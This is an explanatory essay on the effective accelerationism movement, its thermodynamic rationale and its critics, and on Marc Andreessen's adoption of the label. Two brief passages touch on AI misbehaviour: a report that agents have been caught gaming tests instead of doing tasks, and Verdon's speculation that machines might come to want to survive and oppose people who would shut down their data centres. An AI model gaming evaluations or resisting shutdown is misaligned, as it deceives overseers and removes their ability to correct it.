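# Andreessen Horowitz and effective accelerationism (e/acc)

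## What is effective accelerationism, and who started it?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc ("ee-ack"), is an online movement whose followers want companies to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence, as fast as free markets allow. It began on Twitter in 2022 among people posting under pseudonyms. In 2023, Marc Andreessen, a prominent Silicon Valley investor, added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile.

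Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few become very large. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 lists e/acc's best-known founder among its "patron saints". 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes the manifesto as the formal version of a position that tech executives and Twitter jokers already held.

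That founder posted as Beff Jezos, from the account @BasedBeffJezos. The public did not learn until December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist.

### From late-night talk to a newsletter

Early in the Covid pandemic, Verdon worked on machine learning at a large technology company and used the Jezos account to vent. According to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), he and a handful of other pseudonymous users, many of them also Big Tech employees, began having late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live voice chat feature. They complained about their employers at least as much as about AI policy. Verdon thought big companies taught talented engineers to feel ashamed of their work, and he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes".

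Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" in a tweet in May 2022. Four pseudonymous authors followed with a newsletter the same month: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Verdon has since admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. The name is also a joke, replacing the "altruism" in "effective altruism" (EA) with "accelerationism". EA is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety, meaning research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

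E/acc's followers also had names for their opponents. A "decel", short for decelerationist, is anyone who wants to slow technology down, and Fortune (2023) reported that the favourite targets were people who would slow AI for safety reasons. Émile Torres, a critic of both e/acc and EA, suspects the word echoes "incel", in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023). A "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. Both words are insults, and Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects that e/acc's followers use them to dismiss critics.

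The movement's goals were harder to identify. Asparouhova found no agenda in it, and Verdon himself called it a "meta philosophy". But it did have an ambitious founding argument.

### The argument from physics

The fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted on 10 July. Its few dozen loose bullet points range from the behaviour of molecules to the regulation of AI.

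They begin with the physicist Jeremy England. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work; entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless. England's theory of "dissipative adaptation" concerns matter that sits in a flow of free energy, such as sunlight. Under some conditions, he argues, such matter tends to settle into arrangements that absorb the energy and shed it as heat. He built on a 1999 result by the physicist G. E. Crooks, which compares the chance that a process happens with the chance that it runs in reverse:

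P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS / k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces in its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts between units. Billiard balls that roll to a stop warm the cloth a little. For the shot to reverse, all that heat would have to turn back into the motion of the balls, which is less likely the more heat there is. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy.

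They next treat evolution as a special case of England's principle, because an organism captures free energy to keep itself going, and many copies of it capture more than one does. They treat intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets a creature spot the patterns that lead to food and other resources. They also suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, but give no evidence for this.

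They then extend the argument from organisms to economies, describing states, companies and other groups as "meta-organisms", wholes made up of many agents. In a market, they argue, these compete for resources, which usually flow to whichever of them is useful to civilisation. The two founders therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence. For example, prices and competition get steel to the people who can use it without any one person working out how much the country needs.

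Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. As they word it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or how widely its members differ. Suppose half a population grows at 1% a year and half at 3%. The average is 2% today, and it rises as the faster half crowds out the slower. If everyone grows at 2%, the average stays there. They apply this to companies, laws and cultures, arguing that a society that lets many of these compete will adapt faster than one that a central authority has made uniform. They add that planners work from crude models and partial information, and that the information gets worse as it moves up the hierarchy. In their view, even total surveillance would not fix this, because any model simple enough for a human to read is too simple for the system it describes.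 They also argue that corrupting the few people at the top corrupts everything beneath them.

Much of this restates the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning in the language of physics, and that case doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Fisher's theorem adds less than it seems to, because it concerns inherited differences within a breeding population and applies to companies only by analogy. Using it this way also assumes that the population survives while its failures drop out. Steve Hsu, a physicist who is friendly to e/acc, raised a version of this concern with Verdon on the podcast Manifold in 2026, saying that people who fear AI would accept a lot of variance if someone could remove the outcomes that are very bad for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can remove only those outcomes, because disruptive inventions come from the same unlikely extremes. He may be right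 about inventions, but a population can't adapt if one of those extremes wipes it out.

Jezos and bayeslord derive e/acc's goal from this. They write that it aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that find and use more free energy. Verdon measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command, from that of a planet to that of a star and then a galaxy.

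That goal does not require human beings. The notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos describes himself there as a post-humanist who expects intelligence to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. The founders answer fears of a future of clever machines with no inner life by saying that conscious minds will outcompete such "zombies", but their only support for this is their earlier guess about consciousness.

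### Objections, and Verdon's answer

The physics supports e/acc less than it seems to. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through England's derivation and finds no mistake in it. England compares two states that a system might reach from the same starting point. Which is likelier depends on four quantities: how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could slip back out of it, how much work the system dissipates on average, and how consistent that dissipation is across the possible routes. The e/acc argument relies only on the dissipation, but the other quantities can outweigh it, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet.

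Mercury has no life, yet it takes in and gives off roughly the same total amount of solar energy as the Earth, because it is much smaller but nearer the Sun. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on bare soil or on a tree. England's equations also assume a system that receives energy from outside and sheds heat to its surroundings. The Earth is such a system, but as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole is not, so England's result cannot show that the universe has a "will" of this kind. Torres adds that England's theory is speculative and that England never extended it to companies or capitalism.

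Even if the physics were sound, it would describe what tends to happen, which doesn't settle what anyone ought to want. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, and Torres thinks any philosophy undergraduate would notice it here. In the LessWrong essay's example, many infants once died of natural causes, and people fought to prevent it. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her body will return useful nitrogen to the soil.

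The movement's claim that progress is inevitable also sits uneasily with its call to speed progress up. In *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés quotes its "manifesto" as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If so, it needs no movement to speed it up, and decels are no threat to it. Verdon has never quite resolved this contradiction. On Manifold he said that people do not have the power to stop progress, and a little later he described a world government that stops it.

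His answer to the is-ought charge has become fuller over the years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, he said that the options are "to grow or die" and that we have a responsibility to the people a larger civilisation could support. The second reason is an ordinary moral one that an effective altruist could share, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

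By 2026 he was arguing that physics supplies a better standard than happiness. In his view, pleasure and pain are noisy signals of how likely a creature is to survive, and anyone who maximises the signal ends up with slot machines and virtual-reality headsets. He says it is better to maximise survival itself, which he calls persistence, and to measure it by the free energy that a civilisation captures. He likens critics who want humans at the centre of ethics to those who scolded Galileo for saying that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe. He says he is preparing papers with researchers associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston.

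This shows what Verdon values but doesn't justify it, because physics can measure how much energy a civilisation captures without showing that more is better. His slogan, "Accelerate or die", gives people who already want to survive a reason to accelerate, but it doesn't specify what should survive. Hsu asked him about someone for whom nothing could make up for the loss of human beings. Verdon replied that a humanity that stays as it is will fall behind and die out, and that one that changes quickly will stop resembling the original, so people must choose some mixture of altered biology and machines. The person Hsu described could accept this forecast and still want to delay the loss of human beings.

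### The debt to Nick Land

In a footnote to the notes, the founders acknowledge that the British philosopher Nick Land had already treated capitalism as a form of intelligence. Land is the main source of accelerationism in its older sense, and of the phrase "techno-capital machine" for markets and technology driving each other forward. *Accelerationism*, an essay on that tradition, summarises his picture of capitalism as an autonomous machine that runs beyond human control and uses human desires to advance. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes something like a "brake failure", in which events leave less and less time for decisions and a public debate about acceleration probably comes too late to matter. Land writes as an observer of this process, while Verdon and bayeslord recruit for it. They promise a better future and invite engineers to help build it,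 whereas Land is associated with the disintegration of the human species. Their mood is very different from his, but their doctrine is less so, since a movement with no allegiance to biological life already accepts a good part of what makes Land alarming.

### Forbes, Verdon and Extropic

Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos on 1 December 2023. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Forbes journalists had matched recordings of talks he gave as a physicist to Jezos's voice on Twitter Spaces, gone through securities filings and contacted his investors. An audio forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. Forbes held that his identity was a matter of public interest; the account had just passed 50,000 followers. Verdon thought it was wrong to expose him. He said the pseudonym had let people judge his ideas separately from his career, and that the powerful would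 now know where to apply pressure. His co-founder bayeslord stayed anonymous.

Verdon has a point about pseudonyms, but his description of the account's reach supports Forbes's case. He said many executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of their moves. Readers of Jezos's attacks on AI regulation had no way of knowing that the writer ran an AI start-up.

The start-up is Extropic, which Verdon founded in 2022 with Trevor McCourt. Verdon had left Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and spent about $100,000 on graphics processors. Within two weeks of the Forbes article, Extropic announced $14.1 million in seed funding. It designs AI chips that use probabilistic bits, which fluctuate between 0 and 1 with odds the designers can set, whereas an ordinary bit holds a definite value. Verdon hopes these chips will run AI on far less energy.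 He told Hsu that he gave up an established career in quantum computing for Extropic because he had a limited lifespan and thought this work would let him push civilisation furthest up the Kardashev scale.

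## How did Marc Andreessen come to side with e/acc?

Marc Andreessen talked with Beff Jezos and bayeslord on Twitter Spaces in early March 2023, about ten months after those two launched e/acc. A volunteer's transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023); "pmarca" is Andreessen's Twitter handle. The date is based on one speaker's remark that the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model, had gone onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent that day.

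Another main speaker appears only as "Amjad". He talked about the AI in Replit, a tool for writing software, as something "we" had programmed, so he is almost certainly Amjad Masad, whom a16z's podcast notes name as Replit's chief executive.

The transcript is not verbatim. It comes from the archive of Bryan Bishop, a programmer who types up talks as people speak. Bishop can type 200 words a minute, but he told Bitcoin Magazine's *Want to Learn About Bitcoin?* that "sometimes my own ideas spill out" when he fills in gaps. This transcript misspells the name of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze as "Deleauves" and has dots where words seem to be missing. Individual phrases may therefore be wrong, but Andreessen explained himself at enough length that the gist is probably right.

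### "Is that e/acc?"

Masad asked Andreessen how he had come to accelerationism. "I'm not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist, you tell me," Andreessen replied, but he was sure that he was an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said that most accelerationists, on the left or right, want to speed things up to break them, whereas he wanted growth and technology for their benefits.

Andreessen then gave his reasons. He thought the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, rather than change too fast for people to cope with, as the book *Future Shock* had warned about fifty years earlier. Slow progress meant that people missed out on improvements in welfare that would otherwise have happened. He thought it also damaged politics, because in an economy that isn't growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and people turn on each other. He concluded that society needed to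 "slam the throttle forward as hard as possible", and asked, "Is that e/acc?"

"Nailed it," said Jezos.

Andreessen had held most of this view for years. He had been writing in praise of technology since at least 2011, and he published the essay "It's Time to Build" in 2020, two years before e/acc existed. So in the conversation, he described what he already believed and asked whether it matched the label.

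His description also left out much of what makes e/acc distinctive, including thermodynamics, the Kardashev scale and the movement of intelligence into non-biological bodies, yet Jezos accepted it at once. His acceptance is easier to understand given bayeslord's remark a few minutes earlier that the founders had been too busy to write long defences of their ideas, so they put out some principles and left people to recognise them. The vagueness gave critics less to attack, and the label spread because many people already had the "latent beliefs" it described. Andreessen fits that account well, but if believing in faster growth is enough to qualify as e/acc, the fact that he qualified is little evidence that he accepted the rest.

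Jezos also had a reason to be agreeable, because he was running an AI start-up and talking to one of the best-known investors in the industry. There is no sign in the transcript that he needed this incentive to agree with Andreessen, since the two agreed about nearly everything that followed.

Andreessen joked that they were in "violent agreement" and proposed looking for something to disagree about. He argued that for most of history people had admired those who built things, but that over the past fifty years they had come to give the moral credit to those who stop the builders. He partly attributed this to evolution. He speculated that early human groups survived by conforming, since any change might weaken them, and that the brain therefore has a circuit for fear and another for curiosity but none for optimism. He offered little support for this beyond a book about life in ancient cities.

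He was less confident about Nick Land, saying he was no expert but would try to "channel my inner Nick Land". In his summary, writing, mathematics, science and financial markets came together a few centuries ago and started an economic take-off. On this view, a modern company, made up of people and machines working together, is already a crude AI, so people have spent about 300 years building AI "the hard way" and are now going to do it properly.

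Andreessen also described Land's darker conclusion, that the techno-capital machine has its own goals and has enslaved mankind, but he attributed it to Land and wondered whether Land still held it. He had learned enough about the older accelerationism to explain it to others, but he endorsed only its hopeful half. When Masad said that e/acc sees capitalism as something that "keeps giving", Andreessen added, "It's actually good."

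### A shared opponent

Much of the conversation was about e/acc's opponents. Andreessen compared people who want to plan AI's development from above to communists, and feared that governments would adopt their ideas. He thought worries about existential risk had already spread through the big AI companies. He imagined a long contest between companies that lock down their models and "renegade kids" who unlock them, and asked the founders which side they would bet on.

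Andreessen also asked what might turn the dispute violent. He recalled the years when Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was sending bombs to people he linked with modern technology. Andreessen was young, worked in tech and was in the public eye, which made him "an obvious target", and he said he had not opened physical mail since. He said that someone who literally believed the world was ending would do anything to prevent it. Near the end of the conversation, bayeslord disavowed any violence in e/acc's name.

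The Kaczynski story suggests that Andreessen's hostility to doomers had a personal source as well as an economic one. The story is a real precedent for how a few believers might turn to violence, but it doesn't show that doomers are wrong about the danger.

Within about a week, Andreessen was recommending the founders to his followers. On 11 March 2023, the podcast Moment of Zen released *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), in which Jezos and bayeslord discussed AI safety with Nathan Labenz and the hosts. They also covered how e/acc differs from effective altruism, and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In a tweet that day, saved on the recommendation site upcarta (2023), Andreessen called it a gift to have content of "this superb quality" for free. The episode was a debate, so his praise was not quite praise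 for one side, but followers who listened would have heard the founders explain the movement, including parts he had left out of his own definition.

In June he attacked the same opponents in an essay of his own. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reported that the 7,000-word essay targeted "doomers".

In The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova offers a reason why e/acc appealed to technologists like Andreessen, many of whom did not work on AI. She argues that they valued it as a counterweight to public suspicion of the tech industry as a whole, which they feared had become entrenched. Andreessen's complaint in March had also gone beyond AI, to fifty years of slow growth and a culture that honours people for saying no, and AI safety was the newest example of what he already disliked.

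### The profile tag

By 7 September 2023, Andreessen had added "e/acc" to his profile on X (formerly Twitter). The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023), published that day, named him and Garry Tan, of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, as two people who had signalled their support in this way. The newspaper wrote only that they "appear to be" among the movement's proponents.

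That caution was sensible, because a tag is easy to add or remove and doesn't show which of a movement's claims its user accepts. The "e/acc" tag was also fashionable. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, joked that the founders now using it were the ones who used to have bored apes, cartoons bought by crypto enthusiasts, as their profile pictures. But Andreessen's tag meant more than most people's, because he had already spent an evening's worth of time talking with the movement's founders and knew what they stood for.

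Smith also describes the e/acc subculture as inspired by Andreessen, which reverses the order of events. Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, and in March 2023 Andreessen was still asking its founders what the term covered. He had the tag on his profile more than five weeks before he published his manifesto. Andreessen did give the movement publicity. The Irish Times was explaining an "obscure philosophy" to its readers because "e/acc" had begun to appear in the profiles of people like him.

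### The patron saints

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. It ends with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", which he offers "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". He promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist too.

@BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first and second only because the list is in alphabetical order by first name and the "@" sign sorts before the letters. The third entry is another Twitter account, @PessimistsArc, and the fourth is the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. Their inclusion matters more than their position, because the movement was 17 months old and Andreessen had put two of its pseudonymous posters on a list with Adam Smith and John von Neumann.

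The list is too mixed to be a statement of doctrine, so a place on it can only mean that Andreessen thought someone worth reading. It includes Nick Land and Friedrich Hayek, whose ideas e/acc also uses. It also includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism and later supported Mussolini, and John Galt, a character in Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Nobody could agree with both Ludwig von Mises, who argued that a socialist economy could not work, and Bertrand Russell, who was a socialist, yet both are on the list. Russell also campaigned for a world government, which bayeslord had told Andreessen he feared.

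The text gives somewhat better evidence of influence. Andreessen credits particular ideas to many of his saints, such as the techno-capital machine to Land and comparative advantage to the economist David Ricardo, but none to Jezos or bayeslord. He does, however, write that techno-optimists believe in "embracing variance". The phrase isn't unique to e/acc, but seven months earlier, in March, Andreessen had heard Jezos urge companies and regulators to "embrace the variance" so that civilisation would adapt faster.

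He also writes, "We believe in accelerationism", and defines this as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He never uses "e/acc" or "effective accelerationism" in the manifesto, and instead asks readers to adopt the name "Techno-Optimist". Andreessen also posted the manifesto on his Substack, where a reader named Max Olson shared it with a note that lists "e/acc and others" alongside Andreessen's ideology. Olson thus treated them as related but separate, a distinction that much of the press coverage missed.

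404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* placed him at the extreme end of e/acc. It cited the movement's tag on his Twitter account, his direct links to two of its leaders, and his use of its framing of a struggle between good accelerationists and bad decelerationists. These facts are accurate and make his sympathy hard to doubt. They don't show that he was at the extreme end, because he had not yet endorsed e/acc's most extreme ideas, about the will of the universe and the replacement of biological life.

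### The OpenAI weekend

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The next afternoon, Andreessen posted "E/acc!", according to Lichtenberg's *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (2023).

He also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of General Fabrication. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had wasted their one chance on a ridiculous stunt and that everyone was now ready to throw them out of polite company. Jezos replied to Parlmer that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate and subvert, and he advised founders to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly". Lichtenberg doesn't say whether Andreessen shared that reply too.

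Many people in Silicon Valley were posting similarly angry messages. David Sacks, another investor, wanted founders and investors to replace OpenAI's board and the company to give up its non-profit structure. Andreessen stood out for his choice of slogan. In March he had wondered whether the term applied to him, and by November he was using it in the fight over who should run OpenAI.

Lichtenberg concludes that Andreessen saw the affair as accelerationists against doomers, and the posts support this. They are weaker evidence about the affair itself. Press reports pointed to a dispute over safety, but Lichtenberg noted that outsiders did not yet know exactly why the board had acted. Andreessen took a side before the reasons were known, which suggests that by then he sorted AI news into the movement's two camps almost by habit. The posts don't show how much of the founders' philosophy he accepted,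 since one word and a few reposts are as consistent with the modest definition he gave in March as with anything stronger.

### The tag disappears

Andreessen later removed "e/acc" from his display name. 404 Media saw the tag there in October 2023, but by June 2026 it was gone and the name included an American flag. He doesn't seem to have explained the change, and no report appears to give a date for it.

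Replacing "e/acc" with the flag in his profile is weak evidence that he had exchanged one cause for another, just as adding "e/acc" had been weak evidence of his beliefs. There is also some evidence that he did not break with e/acc. In August 2025 the firm posted Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, an interview for the philosophy podcast Hermitix. According to its description, the discussion starts from the "thermodynamic roots" of e/acc, the part of the doctrine that he had left out when he asked Jezos whether he belonged.

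## What do Andreessen and e/acc share, and where do they differ?

Andreessen and the founders of e/acc explain progress in much the same way. In the manifesto, Andreessen adopts Land's "techno-capital machine" and explains how it works. He says competition and specialisation lower prices, buyers spend the savings on other things, and entrepreneurs use more people and machines to supply them. He calls the market "a form of intelligence", as Jezos and bayeslord had in 2022. Like them, he relies on Hayek's case against central planning, writing that the centre "knows nothing".

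He and the founders also agree that progress depends on intelligence and energy. Andreessen wants each to increase the other without limit. He would raise everyone's energy use to the level "we" have, then multiply it by 1,000. If "we" are Americans, each person uses roughly 9 kilowatts for all purposes. Eight billion people living that way would use about 70 trillion watts, and a thousand times that is around two-fifths of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Andreessen doesn't mention the Kardashev scale in the manifesto, but his target is close to its first level. The waste heat would make the Earth unlivable, so the target suits only a civilisation that has spread beyond it, which he and Verdon both want.

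Andreessen and Verdon want more energy for different reasons. Andreessen writes that more energy allows more people and better lives. He borrows the economist Julian Simon's idea that people are "the ultimate resource", and he thinks the population could easily reach 50 billion. Verdon measures progress by the energy captured. He told Manifold that when people ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he asks them what suffering is, because physics has no objective quantity for it.

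On the same podcast, Hsu imagined aliens visiting in the far future and finding that our successors capture half the Sun's energy, perhaps using minds very unlike ours. Verdon agreed that this fairly described what e/acc wants. If humans had died out centuries earlier, that civilisation would still score very well on Verdon's scale, but the people Andreessen wants the energy to serve would be gone.

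### Who works for whom

Andreessen insists in the manifesto that "all the machines work for us" and that people will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He keeps Land's phrase but rejects Land's conclusion that the machine has enslaved mankind. He gives little argument for this. He concedes that machines take away some of our choices by making decisions for us, but replies that material abundance gives us more freedom than we lose. That reply is reasonable for a route planner but less reassuring for machines cleverer than their owners, because he assumes the owners will stay in charge.

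Verdon makes no such promise. He told Hsu that some people will alter their genes, some will merge with machines, and some machines will live entirely apart from humans, and that he is "at peace" with all these paths. He hopes humans and machines will live in symbiosis, and he thinks biology is neglected, since the human brain runs on only about 20 watts. But he wants human culture to adapt to the survival of machines, as well as the other way round. Andreessen sees AI as a program that people own and control, so in his view it has no interests that people need to accommodate.

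Andreessen and e/acc differ less on altering people. Andreessen looks forward to "joined human and machine intelligence" and writes that technology expands what it can mean to be human, so he could probably accept a lot of enhancement. But in the manifesto he never accepts a future without people.

Andreessen's argument also doesn't depend on e/acc's physics. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, James Pethokoukis, who had just published *The Conservative Futurist*, wrote that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. A conservative who likes markets and growth can accept all of it without any view on thermodynamics.

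Andreessen describes techno-optimism as a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies that he is a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is right about the politics, since Andreessen names socialism, central planning and "statism" as enemies. On utopia, Andreessen says he takes people as they are and expects change to be gradual, but this fits poorly with his hope that as many prices as possible will fall to effectively zero.

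### The Hermitix interview

Andreessen has discussed the physics at least once, in the Hermitix interview that the firm republished on 22 August 2025. The chapter list in Andreessen and Ellis shows about six minutes on explaining e/acc and almost six on "Thermodynamics, Life, and Human Progress". Much of the rest is about stagnation, the fear of new technology, nuclear power and the role of elites, which he also covers in his essays. According to the firm's description, he argues that AI is best understood as code and that today's worries about it resemble the debates over nuclear power. The description doesn't cover whether he believes that the universe favours e/acc or whether he would accept non-human successors.

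The conversation may also be older than its date suggests. One chapter is about superconductors, which excited many technologists in the summer of 2023 after South Korean researchers claimed to have made one that works at room temperature. If Andreessen recorded the interview then, he knew the thermodynamic argument before he wrote the manifesto and left it out, and the interview is not evidence of his later view of e/acc.

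### Deaths from delay

Andreessen and e/acc's founders make the same three arguments against "decels" (people who want to slow technological progress), whatever they think about the distant future. They argue that delay causes deaths, that safety measures lead to central control, and that the people who call for them have bad motives.

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented, such as those from car crashes, pandemics and soldiers being killed by their own side, are "a form of murder". His underlying point is that people also die because of caution, and that these victims are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. His main example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, for keeping civilian reactors from spreading,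 and calls this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

"Murder" is the wrong word for people who are trying to save lives. If it applied to them, it would also apply to anyone who rushed out a system that killed people. But delay does cause harm, and the way to judge that harm is to compare it with the harm the delay might prevent.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that delaying AI by a year costs one million lives. About eight billion people are alive. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of losing all of them by

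1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125

or 0.0125 percentage points, which is one chance in 8,000. If the whole risk is one in a million, then even a delay that removed it completely would save 8,000 lives on average, at a cost of a million. If the risk is 5% and a year of safety work brings it down to 4.9%, the delay saves eight million lives on average for the same cost. Andreessen's own hopes make the case for delay stronger, because extinction would also rule out his 50 billion people. With that many at stake, the break-even point falls to 0.002 percentage points.

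The calculation assumes that a delay reduces the risk. Verdon told Hsu's co-interviewer that even if America and China agreed to pause, they would secretly carry on, because there is too much to gain. Researchers may also need to build powerful systems to learn how to make them safe. In either case, a delay could lead to deaths without reducing the risk. But if a delay does help, even a fairly small risk justifies it, so the dispute depends on how large the risk is.

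### The toaster

Andreessen puts the risk of AI deciding to kill everyone close to zero. He gave his reasons in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay a16z published on 6 June 2023. In it he discusses five fears about AI and rejects four: that it will kill us, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. He then adds one of his own, that China will dominate AI, and calls this the greatest risk.

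Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It will not come alive, he writes, "any more than your toaster will". He also considers the fear unscientific, and asks what would disprove it and how anyone would know that danger was near.

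But a machine doesn't have to be alive to be dangerous. A chess program isn't alive, yet it will take your queen if that helps it win. Many safety researchers worry that a far more capable system could harm people while pursuing some objective, even if it has no survival instinct.

Andreessen is right to demand a testable hypothesis, but his own claim that AI has no goals should be tested too. If it is true, AI agents should not pursue aims that nobody gave them. Yet researchers have repeatedly caught agents using tricks to score well on tests instead of doing the task. That counts against his comparison of AI to a toaster, though it doesn't show that such agents would kill anyone.

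Verdon thinks machines might come to want to survive, an idea Andreessen calls a category error in his toaster argument. Verdon told Hsu that today's models have little interest in their own survival because they start up, do a bit of work from some notes and shut down again. He added that this might change, and that machines that wanted to survive could become the enemies of people who wanted to bomb their data centres.

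The toaster comparison also addresses only the risk that an AI will itself want to harm people. Andreessen agrees that AI will help terrorists and hostile governments, and a terrorist with a bioweapon can have the motive that the machine lacks. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. That may work, but only if the defenders keep up, which is uncertain.

The firm still promotes the argument. The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) is a conversation about the essay, and its description calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced". The firm released the episode again on 5 January 2026, according to its podcast listing.

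### Lenin and the "priestly class"

A pause on AI works only if everyone observes it. Hsu gave the example of Singapore, which would win if it carried on while every other country stopped. Preventing that would take an authority with power over computers everywhere. Verdon thinks such an authority would attract the people least fit to run it, who could then use the only powerful AI to control everyone else.

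The founders had this fear early on. In the March 2023 conversation, according to the diyhpl.us transcript, bayeslord traced part of e/acc's origin to philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He said, in what he admitted was a loose paraphrase, that Bostrom recommended a world government with predictive policing and a "global panopticon", meaning surveillance of everyone.

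Andreessen described a "priestly class" of intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford who would work out the best path for civilisation and use the state to impose it. He called this "the communist impulse" and cited Lenin as a precedent. In his telling, Lenin spent 25 years as a crank writing articles that nobody read. Then, during the First World War, Germany put him on a sealed train to Russia with a large amount of gold to damage an enemy. Andreessen concluded that people should "beware of scribblers" and of governments that support them. He thought the European Union might be one such government because it had already adopted the precautionary principle.

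Lenin's career shows that believers in a fringe theory can take over a state, but it doesn't help anyone tell which fringe theories are dangerous. Andreessen's warning covered anyone with "a large and cohesive philosophy", which fits Jezos and bayeslord fairly well, and seven months later he published a manifesto of his own.

Most safety rules are also a long way from world government. Many countries test medicines and certify aircraft without becoming dictatorships. Andreessen replies in the June essay that the slippery slope is "an inevitability". He says he watched up close as social media companies came under pressure to ban a few kinds of speech, then more and more. His warning is fair for rules on what AI may say, but he also accepts that every country bans some content, so a few restrictions don't always lead to total control.

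Andreessen's argument about big companies is stronger because it doesn't depend on a dictator. He borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers", in which Baptists sincerely wanted Prohibition and bootleggers profited from it. He says the same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed new banking rules and the biggest banks ended up bigger. AI rules could likewise protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. Bayeslord added a security argument for spreading AI widely. If a few companies keep powerful models to themselves, everyone else's defences fall behind, and criminals have more to gain from building such a model.

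These are good reasons to write rules carefully, but leaving AI to the market can concentrate power too. Verdon says the greatest danger is one company or country getting far ahead of the rest, and he thinks Anthropic may be close to building a "singleton", a single AI that dominates all others. Anthropic is a private company, and no central planner put it in that position. Verdon's remedy is open-source AI, which would spread power more widely but also give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wanted them.

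His position on regulation has softened a little. He told Hsu's co-interviewer that he used to want no centralisation at all, but now thinks some balance is important. He could imagine a single broad control over AI, much as America's central bank sets interest rates. But he thinks no regulation is best until people understand how the technology works.

### The "demoralization campaign"

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has run against technology and life for six decades. He gives it twelve names, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "risk management".

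These names cover people who want very different things, such as an engineer worried about human extinction and a moderator removing abuse from a social network. Andreessen knew this. His June essay described the first group's frustration that the second was taking over its vocabulary, but by October he was treating both as part of one campaign.

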